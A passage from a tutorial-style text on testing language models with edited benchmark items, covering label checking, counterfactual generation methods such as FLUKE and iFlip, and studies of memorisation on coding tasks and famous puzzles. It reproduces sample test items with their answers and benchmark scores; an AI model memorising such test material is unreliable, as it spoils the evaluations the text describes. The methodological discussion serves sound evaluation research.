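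Shortcuts of this kind mainly help models that have trained on similar items. Publishing the program is therefore risky, because developers could use it to generate unlimited training data. Publishing one batch of items does less harm than publishing a hand-written contrast set, since the tester can generate another batch. To also catch models that have memorised methods, the tester has to write new templates.

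## Edits written by language models and how to check them

A language model can edit texts that no template covers, such as a film review or a patient's history. But unlike the program that writes football reports, it has no list of facts that determines the new answer. Its edit may not make the intended answer correct, so testers have to find and discard the bad edits.

### The usual procedure

Testers usually choose the new answer first. They then:

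1. prompt a model for the smallest edit that would make this answer correct;
2. run a program that discards outputs with formatting errors or too many changes;
3. have people check the rest, or a random sample of it;
4. discard the edits that fail.

A careful prompt prevents some bad edits. The prompt below is for editing the race passage from earlier: "Ana ran the race in 50 minutes, Ben in 54 minutes and Carl in 58 minutes. Carl came last." The edit should change the answer to "Who won?" from Ana to Ben.

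| Instruction to the model | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Edit the passage so that "Ben" becomes the only correct answer. | Edits that change nothing, ties, and questions with no clear answer |
| Change as few words as possible, and leave the question alone. | Rewrites so large that a failure could have many causes |
| Change the facts. Do not state who won. | Passages that give the answer away |
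| Make sure that every other sentence is still true. | Contradictions, such as Ana taking 60 minutes although Carl came last |
| If no small edit works, reply "impossible". | Forced edits towards an answer that nothing could make correct |
| Below the passage, list your changes and show why Ben won. | Mistakes that a hurried checker would overlook |

A model can ignore or misapply any of these instructions, so the later steps matter more than the prompt.

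### How FLUKE checked its edits

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure with unusually thorough checks, but they specified kinds of edit instead of choosing new answers. GPT-4o applied up to 17 kinds of edit to items from six tasks. Some affect only the surface, such as spelling, capitals and punctuation. Others change word forms, sentence structure, connecting words, style or dialect. Negation and swapping two people's roles ("Bob sued Bill" becomes "Bill sued Bob") are the most likely to change the correct answer. Negation takes five forms, so "They were afraid of the robots" can become "not afraid", "afraid of none of the robots", "seldom afraid", "fearless" or "not unafraid".

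A program first discarded edits that changed more characters than expected. For the four classification tasks, crowd workers then checked the rest in two stages, at a total cost of €7,233. In the first stage, they judged whether GPT-4o had made the right kind of edit and whether the text was fluent. Style changes passed 93% of the time, negations 73%, and role swaps 59%.

In the second stage, workers labelled the edited texts without seeing the original labels. The researchers dropped items that workers marked "neutral" or "not sure". Negation changed the label of 53% of the sentiment items, 49% of the items about whom a pronoun refers to, and 41% of the items about contradictions in a dialogue. A tester who assumed that negation always reverses the answer would have mislabelled about half of these items. Role swaps changed the label of 82% of the pronoun items but only 33% of the dialogue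 items.

For mathematics problems and instruction following, the researchers skipped the first stage and checked the labels themselves. In one problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a school team, and the question is how many students are not. The answer is 17. GPT-4o changed "are on" to "are not on", which makes the answer 7, and the researchers kept the edit with the new label. They rejected an edit that replaced "blue birds" with "sprat birds" in a problem about counting blue birds, because nobody can tell whether a sprat bird is blue.

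The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model got exactly one of the two versions right.

| Task | GPT-4o, negation | DeepSeek R1, negation | GPT-5, negation | GPT-5, spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions in a dialogue | 31.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| Following instructions | 24.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 6.2 |
| Whom a pronoun refers to | 21.4 | 30.6 | 22.4 | 7.1 |
| Mathematics problems | 15.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

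Negation caused far more trouble than misspellings, and using a larger model helped less with negation. On the mathematics problems, going from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion one cut the spelling figure from 10% to 2%, but the negation figure only from 22% to 17%. The 405-billion version did no better on negation, at 18%. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit to expect did not consistently help.

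These figures are a poor measure of equivariance because they mix items whose answer changed with items whose answer stayed the same, so a model could be failing on either kind. A model counts as robust if it gets both versions wrong, and as unstable if it gets only the edited version right. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret the mathematics result as a sign of memorisation, but the score does not measure how often a model gave the old answer. GPT-5's 7% is about seven problems, so a few wrong labels could account for much of it.

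GPT-4o both wrote the edits and was tested on them. The researchers found no clear link between the kinds of edit it wrote well and the kinds it handled well when tested. More importantly, people supplied the labels, so when GPT-4o misunderstood an edit it had written, the label was not automatically wrong.

### An edit that flips a prediction may leave the answer unchanged

Much of the research on model-written edits has a different purpose, which is to explain a classifier by finding a small edit that changes its output. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe a method of this kind called iFlip. It works as follows, taking a news report as the example:

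1. The classifier labels the original report, say as "Sports".
2. A language model edits the report towards another label, say "Business".
3. The classifier labels the edited report. If it outputs "Business", the process stops and keeps the edit.
4. Otherwise the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to a set number of rounds.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that influenced it most, or the language model's critique of its own edit.

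When Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the edits and the critiques, the edits flipped a BERT classifier's output for 99.6% of film reviews, 90.0% of news reports and 56.6% of inference items with an edited premise. With a single direct request, the figures were 92.4%, 41.6% and 40.2%. Much of the gain seems to come from repeated attempts. When the smaller OLMo 2 7B edited the premises, a single request flipped 30.5% and repeated attempts without feedback flipped 50.8%. Feedback that named random words raised this to 67.2%, more than any genuine feedback did.

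Wang and colleagues call an edit valid if the classifier outputs the target label. That makes sense for explaining a classifier. An equivariance test needs an edit that changes the correct answer, and the classifier's output can't establish that. There are four possible cases:

| | Classifier outputs the target label | Classifier does not |
|---|---|---|
| The edit makes the target label correct | iFlip keeps a sound edit | iFlip rewrites a sound edit that the classifier got wrong |
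| The edit does not make it correct | iFlip keeps a bad edit that fooled the classifier | iFlip rewrites a bad edit |

An equivariance test is meant to find sound edits that the classifier gets wrong, but iFlip keeps rewriting those edits. The same classifier would score 100% on the successful edits, because an edit counts as successful only if the classifier gives it the intended label. Each rewrite is also another chance to fool the classifier, for instance by mentioning a club's "shares" in what is still a match report.

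Nobody checked how many of the edits changed the correct label. Three participants rated edits to ten news reports for how well they explained the classifier's decision, how satisfying they were and how practical. There is some indirect evidence from a further experiment, in which the researchers trained classifiers on OLMo's edits and tested them on edits written by people:

- On film reviews, adding OLMo's edits to the training data raised accuracy from 50.1% to between 71.1% and 90.9%, depending on the feedback. Training on human edits gave 91.3%.
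- On inference items with an edited premise, accuracy went from 33.4% to between 27.0% and 33.0%, compared with 50.9% after training on human edits.

Most of the edited film reviews therefore probably had the right label. Many of the edited inference items may have been mislabeled, although correct edits that didn't help training would produce the same result.

*MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes edits that flip the true label from edits that aim to change a model's prediction. Its method produces the second kind by training a language model to write small edits that change that model's own predictions. The same model therefore writes the edit and makes the prediction that determines whether the edit worked. The 25.3% validity rate in the clinical study described earlier also refers to changes in a model's own answers.

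iFlip keeps only edits that one particular classifier gave the target label. MACRO makes a change in the model's own prediction more likely but does not guarantee one. FLUKE's checks establish what label people gave the edited text, without relying on any model's prediction. This is much closer to what an equivariance test needs.

### Models that answer their own edited questions

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models edit multiple-choice questions and then answer the edited questions themselves. Two of their twelve tests work this way:

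- **Previous answer.** The model rewrites the question so that the option just before the original correct one becomes the only correct answer. The options stay as they are. With the options London, Paris, Madrid and Berlin, "What is the capital of France?" could become "What is the capital of England?"
- **None of the above.** The model rewrites the question so that every original option is wrong, and adds "none of the above". With the options 8, 9, 10 and 11, "What is 3 + 5?" could become "What is 3 + 15?"

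The questions came from five benchmarks, including medical and financial ones. The researchers excluded multiple-choice questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. They also excluded questions where "none of the above" made no sense, for instance because the options covered every possibility.

The model agrees with itself if it picks the option that it was supposed to make correct. Guessing would produce agreement 25% of the time with four options and 20% with five, so the researchers adjusted for chance:

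adjusted agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, picked "none of the above" in 77% of cases, which gives (0.77 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.71. The table shows the adjusted agreement of four of the models, with standard errors.

| Model | None of the above | Previous answer |
|---|---|---|
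| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.26 ± 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31 ± 0.21 | 0.47 ± 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 ± 0.16 | 0.42 ± 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.17 |

Scores varied widely on "none of the above", where GPT-5.2 did little better than guessing. Gemini had the highest score on that test and the lowest on the previous-answer test. Judging from the standard errors, each score is based on only about 9 to 17 questions, so the differences on the previous-answer test could easily be due to chance. In the medical part of the study, average agreement across models and topics was 0.47 for "none of the above" and 0.61 for the previous answer. It was 0.94 when a model only had to recognise an example of a concept that it had written itself.

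When a model answers its own edited question as intended, that does not show that the edit was valid or that the answer is right. Suppose a model has to edit the question "What is the capital of New Zealand?", with the options Sydney, Wellington, Canberra and Auckland, so that Sydney becomes correct. If the model wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, it may change "New Zealand" to "Australia" and then answer "Sydney". The edit and the answer match because they come from the same error, but the correct answer is Canberra.

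Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the model writes the same bad question but correctly answers "Canberra" the second time. The test counts this as a failure. Agreement therefore means that the edit and the answer are either both right or both wrong, and someone still has to check which.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models' consistency across all twelve tests with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. This pattern appeared between models but not between topics within a model, and it weakened a lot when the researchers left out one of the tests. With so few models, the result is weak evidence that consistency does harm, but it gives no reason to treat consistent answers as more likely to be right.

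### Which errors each check misses

The easiest check is to have a second model answer the edited question. Its prompt should not include the intended answer, because a model that only has to confirm an answer may tend to do so. This check catches many occasional mistakes but misses systematic errors that both models share. Choosing a second model that is good at the task does not guarantee a reliable check. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), the judge models that did best on the tasks themselves still agreed only weakly with people about what label an edited text should have. The relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the edits also affected the results.

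A model can also reject good edits. Mancoridis and Hitzig had GPT-5 Pro check whether 200 outputs followed their formatting instructions, and told it to reject an output when in doubt. It rejected 37. The researchers reviewed ten of these and found nothing wrong. If a model wrongly rejects mostly difficult edits, the finished test will be too easy.

Having several models vote removes more of the random errors. If three models each mislabel 10% of yes-or-no items independently, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of them, but if all three make the same mistakes, it is still wrong on 10%. Real models fall in between, and research that Mancoridis and Hitzig cite found that leading models often make highly correlated mistakes. A unanimous vote can therefore be wrong, particularly about a common misconception.

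A program or solver calculates correctly and can detect that a problem has no solution or more than one, but it can't detect errors in translating the text into a formula. In the problem about the school team, a model that overlooks the added "not" will enter the old formula, and the program will return 17. The program also can't detect awkward wording or a contradiction in a sentence that was left out of the formula.

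Expert review is the strongest check on most material because an expert in the subject can catch false facts, ambiguous wording and implausible cases. Experts still make mistakes in long calculations, where a program does better, and their answers can go out of date. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, checked the reference answers to questions about current facts before attributing errors to the models. Of the annotation errors they found, 86% arose because the facts or the source pages had changed.

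Experts are expensive, so testers often show them only a sample. Hu and colleagues had a language model make true documents false through small edits, and added the false versions to the material that models had to read. Two people checked 30 of the 144 questions and could identify the correct answer every time. That is reassuring, but if 12 of the 144 questions were faulty, a random sample of 30 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

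A sensible compromise is to run the automated checks on every edit and have an expert review the edits on which the checks disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, nobody would find the errors that all the models share.

### What a 10% rate of wrong labels does to the score

Suppose a test has 1,000 edited items, 100 of them with a wrong label, and a model truly fails on 5%. On the 900 correctly labelled items, it fails 45 times. On the other 100, its correct answers don't match the label and count as failures. Assume for now that its few wrong answers there don't match either. The reported failure rate is then (45 + 100) / 1,000 = 14.5%. In general,

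reported rate = 0.9 × true rate + 10%

| True failure rate | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 11.8% |
| 5% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 55.0% |

The distortion matters most for models that rarely fail. A model that fails on 5% of items fails 2.5 times as often as one that fails on 2%, but the reported rates of 14.5% and 11.8% make them look similar.

These false failures can also look like the error that an equivariance test is meant to find. If the labels are wrong because the edits didn't change the correct answer, a perfect model will give the old answer on all 100 of those items and appear to ignore one edit in ten.

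Wrong labels can also hide mistakes that the tested model shares with the labelling model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are mislabelled, and the tested model gives the same wrong answer as the label on all 100. If it also fails on 2% of the other 900, its true failure rate is 11.8% (118 items), but its reported rate is 1.8%.

A tester who knows the rate of wrong labels can reverse the formula to find the true failure rate, as long as the model doesn't share the labelling mistakes. But estimating the rate of wrong labels precisely takes a large sample. If an expert checks 100 labels and finds 10 wrong, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.5% to 17.4%. With that interval, a reported failure rate of 14.5% is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0% to 9.5%.

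It is usually better to recheck every item the model failed. In the first example, the tester would recheck 145 items instead of 1,000. This would remove all 100 false failures and leave 45 real ones among 900 good items, which is the true failure rate of 5%. Rechecking failures can't reveal wrong labels that the model happened to match, so the tester should also check a random sample of the passes.

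## Testing when the new answer is not known

A tester can often see that an edit has made the old answer wrong without knowing the new one. Suppose Ana's time in the race passage goes up from 50 minutes to 56. Ben finished in 54 minutes, so Ana did not win. A simpler test can then fail the model if it still answers "Ana". With 200 runners this would save a lot of work, because the tester would only have to find one runner who beat Ana.

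If an edit makes the old answer wrong and the model still gives it, the model has certainly made a mistake. But the test passes any other answer, even a wrong one such as "Carl" when Ben won. The rate at which the model repeats the old answer is therefore a lower bound on its true failure rate.

### Flagging an output that stays the same

The test can work even if the tester knows neither answer. In *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, Gupta, He and colleagues (2020) assumed that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation. They replaced or removed words in 200 English news sentences and put both versions through Google Translate and Bing. In one sentence, the South "has emerged" as a hub of car manufacturing. When they changed this to "has died", the Chinese translation stayed the same, so it had to be wrong for at least one of the two sentences.

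Replacing words produced 799 pairs of sentences with identical translations, of which 452 (56.6%) contained a real mistranslation. In the rest, the edited sentence was faulty or meant the same as the original. A stricter filter left 28 pairs, all with real errors, but discarded the other 424 errors. Removing words caused another kind of false alarm, because the system sometimes filled in what was missing, such as by translating "Three later" as "three months later".

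Searching for failures can make false alarms more common. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for changes to a question that made BERT more confident in its original answer. BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline's new name was after a Spanish attack. Replacing "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question raised the probability to 99%.

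The researchers then read 100 successful edits of each kind. Of the edits that swapped names, 84% were valid and 5% left the old answer correct. Of those that swapped other words, 51% were valid and 15% left the old answer correct, for example by changing "annual" fees to "every year" fees. A search for edits that don't change the model's answer will find some where the answer shouldn't change.

The problem persists in newer models. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. They read 937 of the flagged cases and found real faults in about 60%. That percentage also covers tests in which the output should stay the same.

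### Fifty programming problems with a word swapped

Programming problems often come with tests, which can show whether a model has returned the old solution. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, edited 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Six models wrote Python programs for the edited problems, and the researchers ran them against the original tests.

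For example, a problem might ask for the largest number in a list, with an original test where the input is 3, 8, 5 and the correct output is 8. If "largest" is changed to "smallest", the correct output becomes 3. A program that still returns 8 passes the old test, which suggests that the model ignored the edit. If a program failed the old tests, the researchers counted that as a reaction to the edit.

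They made three kinds of edit, applying up to ten in a row to each problem:

- **Swap:** replace one pivotal word, such as "max" with "min".
- **Jargon:** replace an ordinary word with an obscure technical term.
- **Deletion:** remove a tenth of the remaining text.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the swaps and the jargon. The researchers also tried replacing the name of the function that the model had to write with the neutral name "solved", because a descriptive name can reveal the original task. They collected 11,853 generations in total. The table shows how often the programs passed the old tests.

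| Edit | Original function name | Function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 46% | 34% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |

With the original name visible, 54% of generations therefore "reacted" to the swaps. With the name hidden, 66% did.

If a swap changes the text to ask for the minimum but leaves the function named "findMax", the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name may still have detected the swap. Hiding the name removes this contradiction but also removes information, so some of the additional failures could be programs that solve neither the original problem nor the swapped one.

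Three of the models were reasoning variants, which work through a problem before answering: o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To save money, the researchers ran these only with the name hidden. The reasoning variants passed the old tests more often than the ordinary variants, by 4.0 percentage points on jargon and 1.6 points on swaps. The paper's abstract says that reasoning variants are less sensitive to a changed word, but only the jargon difference was statistically significant.

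### What a pass or a failure on the old tests can mean

The original tests cannot distinguish adaptation from other reasons for failing, or an ignored edit from an edit that changed nothing:

| What the model wrote | Old tests | How the study counts it |
|---|---|---|
| The old solution, although the task has changed | Pass | Ignored the edit |
| A correct solution to an edited problem whose answers are the same as before | Pass | Ignored the edit |
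| A correct solution to the changed problem | Fail | Reacted |
| A broken program, or a failed attempt at the old problem | Fail | Reacted |

The case in the last row is common enough to matter. On average, 8–15% of the problems were unsolved before any edit, so a model that ignored every swap would still seem to react to some. Leaving those problems out lowers the share that reacted from 54% to between 46% and 50%. However, judging by the number of generations, the study's averages seem to include the unedited problems. If so, also removing the unedited problems raises the share to between 52% and 57%. Broken programs count as reactions in all these figures.

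The 54% is an average over problems with up to ten swaps, although the abstract presents it as the rate for a single swap. Pass rates kept falling as swaps were added, and by the tenth they were below 30% for most of the ordinary models. The first swap alone therefore probably had a weaker effect than the average suggests.

Successive swaps can also undo one another. Ismailov and Asanova stopped editing a problem when its exact wording came up again, but swaps can cancel out without restoring the wording. Suppose a problem asks for the first number in ascending order, which is the smallest. Changing "first" to "last" makes the answer the largest number. Then changing "ascending" to "descending" makes it the smallest again, so a good model should return the old solution.

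Some jargon edits arguably never changed the task. One problem asks how many segments a text has, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. The edits replaced "characters" with "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and other terms. All six models kept splitting the text at the spaces, which the researchers describe as a complete return to the original task. But "two words" has two segments whatever the non-space characters are called. Claude had been instructed to write a question that "will not pass the same test cases", but it does not seem to have done so here.

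The 46% pass rate is therefore not even a lower bound on how often models ignored a swap. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that a pass shows only that a program is compatible with the original task, and recommend grading programs on the edited task.

### Writing a new solution and new tests

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, avoid this problem by editing the solution first:

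1. GPT-5 changes one element of the logic in the original solution.
2. It rewrites the task description to match.
3. The researchers run the new solution on the old test inputs and record its outputs as the new correct answers.
4. GPT-5 and four programmers check that the description matches the solution and that the task is about as hard as before.

One task is to write a number in binary, so 8 becomes "1000". The edited task asks for the digits in reverse order, so the new answer is "0001". An earlier benchmark, *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024), used GPT-4 to write new solutions and tests for edited problems, such as counting only the lowercase vowels in a text.

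Zhang, Chen and colleagues edited 378 short tasks from the MBPP+ benchmark and 1,140 harder ones from BigCodeBench. As a control, they also reworded the original tasks without changing their meaning. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by two sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024.

| Benchmark and model | Original | Reworded | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.7 | 59.5 | 45.5 |
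| MBPP+, 32 billion parameters | 75.1 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| BigCodeBench, 1.5 billion parameters | 22.8 | 23.6 | 9.6 |
| BigCodeBench, 32 billion parameters | 44.0 | 40.7 | 27.0 |

The larger model handled the changes on the short tasks but not on the harder ones. Rewording had little effect, so unfamiliar phrasing is unlikely to explain the drop. Added difficulty is also unlikely to explain it, because the programmers rated 79% of the changed BigCodeBench tasks as similar in difficulty to the originals, and the rest were split about evenly between harder and easier.

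The new tests could explain part of the drop on BigCodeBench. The third step applies only to MBPP+, and the researchers created new tests for BigCodeBench. Such tests can check details that the description leaves out, and the rewording control would not reveal this because it used the original tests.

The researchers also measured how closely each program resembled the old solution. If a failed program looks nothing like the old solution, it probably failed for some reason other than the model ignoring the edit. But resemblance alone is weak evidence that the model ignored the edit, because a correct new solution may differ from the old one in only one element.

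Running both sets of tests would be more direct. When the edit changes the expected outputs, the model has adapted if its program passes the new tests, and has returned the old solution if its program passes only the old ones. If the program passes neither set, the model has failed in some other way.

### Edits that remove needed information

Some edits leave a question with no answer, so the tester knows the correct response is that the answer cannot be determined. If the race passage no longer gives Ben's time, nobody can tell whether he or Ana won. But deleting Carl's time leaves the question answerable, because the passage still says that Carl came last. The tester has to check that the remaining text doesn't supply the missing fact.

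Models often answer questions that cannot be answered as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include underspecified questions and questions with false premises. Training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. One dataset removes everything from each problem except the final question, but deleting a single fact is a better test of whether a model notices a small gap.

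The deletions in the LeetCode study are hard to interpret because the prompt required a program, which discouraged models from asking about missing details. The amount deleted is also unclear. The abstract reports that models still passed 85% of the time with 90% of the prompt deleted, but removing a tenth of the remaining text ten times would leave about 35% of the prompt, a loss of only 65%.

### Finding the clue that a question depends on

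Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, deleted single clues from 53 puzzles set by the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle pairs sentences or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the language's rules and translate new sentences. Each pair is a clue, and the puzzles have 16 clues on average.

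To choose a clue to delete, the researchers calculate a Question Damage Score for each one:

1. Split all the clues into words at the spaces.
2. Find the words that occur in only one clue.
3. For each question, list which of the clues' words appear in the question or its official answer.
4. Count the questions that contain at least one word found only in the clue being scored.

The researchers delete the clue with the highest score. In 46 puzzles, which they call fragile, at least one clue scores above 0. In the other 7, which they call robust, no single deletion removes a word that a question needs. For comparison, they also make a version of each puzzle with a randomly chosen clue deleted.

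Their example is a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language. One clue is "samano tathāgato hoti", meaning "The philosopher is enlightened". It is the only clue that contains "hoti" ("is"), which solvers need in order to translate "rājo gāmassa devo hoti" into English and "The meaning of the world is god" into Pali. According to the researchers, neither question can be answered without the clue.

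A good solver could probably still answer the questions. The puzzle separately lists the words for king, god and village, and another clue shows the possessive ending. The solver can therefore read the first question as "king, village's, god, hoti", and "is" is an obvious guess for "hoti". That guess also gives the solver the word needed for the second question.

The score can be wrong in other ways. It counts "samano" as lost, although a solver could rebuild it from "samane" ("philosophers") in another clue. It can also miss damage, for example when only one clue shows a grammatical rule but all of that clue's words appear in other clues.

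### What the three models did

Majmudar and Filatova told the models to use only the puzzle and to reply "N/A" to any question they could not solve from it. The scores below are the average percentage of correct answers on the puzzles that a model attempted. The last column gives the number of puzzles that the model answered when the puzzle was complete but not after a deletion.

| Model | Full puzzle | Random clue deleted | Highest-scoring clue deleted | New abstentions (random + targeted) |
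|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 0 + 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 10 + 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 0 + 2 |

The deletions caused GPT-5.4 to abstain on none of the 106 shortened puzzles, Gemini on 2 and Claude on 21. Claude abstained about as often after random deletions as after targeted ones, so it does not seem to have been responding to which text was missing. The small changes in score are less informative, because a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions.

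To check the damage scores, the researchers showed each model the full puzzle with its answers and asked whether those answers were still valid for the shortened version. Gemini classified 33 of the 46 fragile puzzles as unsolvable after the targeted deletion, compared with 28 for Claude and 23 for GPT-5.4. The models may therefore have attempted some puzzles because they assessed them as solvable, rightly or wrongly.

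In 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version that it had judged unsolvable as on the full puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova find this hard to explain if Gemini was reasoning from the clues, but many of these cases are weak evidence. In 14 of the 21, the score stayed the same, and in one of those it was 0 both times. The largest gain from a targeted deletion was on a Cherokee puzzle, from 70% to 90%. Each model attempted each version only once, and scores also changed a lot when nothing important seemed to be missing. For example, Gemini's score on an Ulwa puzzle fell from 100% to 60% on a version that it had judged solvable.

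The perfect scores are more convincing. Gemini answered every question correctly on the Estonian, Welsh and Swedish puzzles after the targeted deletion, although it had judged all three versions unsolvable. It must have guessed the missing information, known the language already or remembered the published answers, and the study can't separate these explanations.

The models clearly used some outside knowledge. With every clue removed, GPT-5.4 still scored 17.3%, Claude 15.1% and Gemini 27.0%. GPT-5.4 abstained on only 10 of the 53 puzzles, Claude on 4 and Gemini on none. A model that translates Welsh correctly without the clues has broken the instruction to use only the puzzle, but its translation is still correct.

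Invented problems avoid most of this uncertainty. Majmudar and Filatova contrast their puzzles with TreeCut, a dataset of generated arithmetic problems about things like the prices of burgers and pies. The program builds each problem from a known set of relations that lead to the answer, so it can remove one and guarantee that the answer can no longer be determined. Because the prices are invented, a model cannot get them from elsewhere.

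## Telling an ignored edit from a lack of ability

A model that gets an edited question wrong may have ignored the edit or may lack the ability to answer it. Repeating the answer to the original question suggests that the model ignored the edit, but a model can repeat that answer for several reasons, and each needs its own control.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The model could not have answered the edited question in any wording | Ask a question with the same logic and a different story |
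| Recall | The text resembled something from training, and the model gave the answer that goes with it | Check whether the model can recite the original, or make the same edit to a newly invented item |
| Suspected misprint | The model treated the edit as a slip and answered the question it assumed the user meant | Tell the model that the wording is intended |
| Overlooked edit | The changed words had no effect on the answer | Ask about the changed detail on its own, or show the model the original next to the edited item |

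Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a model may overlook an edit because it recognises the text. All four assume that the old answer is wrong after the edit, so the tester should recheck the label first.

For the football reports, deleting the edited sentence was a simple control for skill. Most puzzles can't be solved with a sentence missing, so they need a different control.

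### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and created "unpuzzles" by editing each one as little as possible to make the answer obvious. Because these edits make the questions easier, added difficulty can't explain a failure, as it could with the hard edits in MATH-Perturb.

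In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

They can't. Each meeting takes one chameleon away from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. If every chameleon were maroon, there would be no purple or yellow ones, so the difference between those two colours would be 0. That difference starts at 2 and can't reach 0 in steps of 3. The other two differences start at 2 and 4, and they can't reach 0 either.

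The edit changes 13 purple chameleons to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. The answer is therefore yes, and a solver can find it without the argument about differences.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the ten models tested.

| Model (2024 to early 2025) | Original puzzles | Edited puzzles |
|---|---|---|
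| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 |

All ten models did worse on the easier questions. However, the writers were told to check that each edit still misled large models, and to try again if it didn't. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would fail on simplified puzzles not selected this way.

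One edit that passed the check changes a puzzle about 100 closed lockers. In the original, the first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on until 100 people have walked past, leaving 10 lockers open. The edited version stops after the second person, which leaves 50 open, but Gemini still answered 10.

### The same logic in a new story

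Malek and colleagues gave 64 of the edited puzzles a new setting to find out whether the models could do the reasoning at all. The chameleons became football fans, of whom 31 support Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. As before, the two equal groups can pair off. Two models wrote the new versions, and the researchers checked them and corrected some.

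| Model | Original puzzle (%) | Edited puzzle (%) | Edited puzzle in a new story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models in this comparison scored higher with the new story, by 5 to 19 points. If they had failed only because they lacked the ability, changing the story would not have helped. Some of the failures therefore seem to come from the resemblance to a famous puzzle.

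Lack of ability may still explain many of the other failures, since o1 also failed 41% of the questions in their new settings. Based on the totals, the share of questions it could answer only in the new setting could be anywhere between 9% and 50%. A tester would have to compare the answers item by item to find the exact figure.

The selection of items probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers wanted edits that large models failed, but they kept a new story only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Some wordings are harder than others for reasons unrelated to memory, so this procedure favored harder wordings among the edits and easier ones among the new stories. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o gained the most and wrote none of the new stories. GPT-4o may still have benefited from the selection, though, since a story that is easy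 for one model is often easy for others.

The two tables also can't come from the same set of marked answers. In the first, o3 solved 85 of the 97 original puzzles. In the second, it solved about 47 of 64, so it would need about 38 correct answers on the other 33 puzzles to reach 85. It is therefore safer to compare scores only within each table.

### What the models wrote

Malek and colleagues also had four people read the solutions from eight of the models and mark any material that belonged to the original puzzle. They found such material in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. Of these, 22 were wrong and nearly identical to the original solution, 10 were wrong in other ways, and 6 reached the right answer. o1 got 39 edited puzzles wrong in total, so 32 of its 39 wrong solutions, or about four fifths, contained recalled material.

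The chameleon puzzle is one of the 6. o1 reused the old proof with the new numbers and found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon island. It concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. This is true, but it doesn't follow, because failing to prove something impossible doesn't prove it possible. o1 never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Reusing a remembered proof can therefore lead to a right answer as well as a wrong one.

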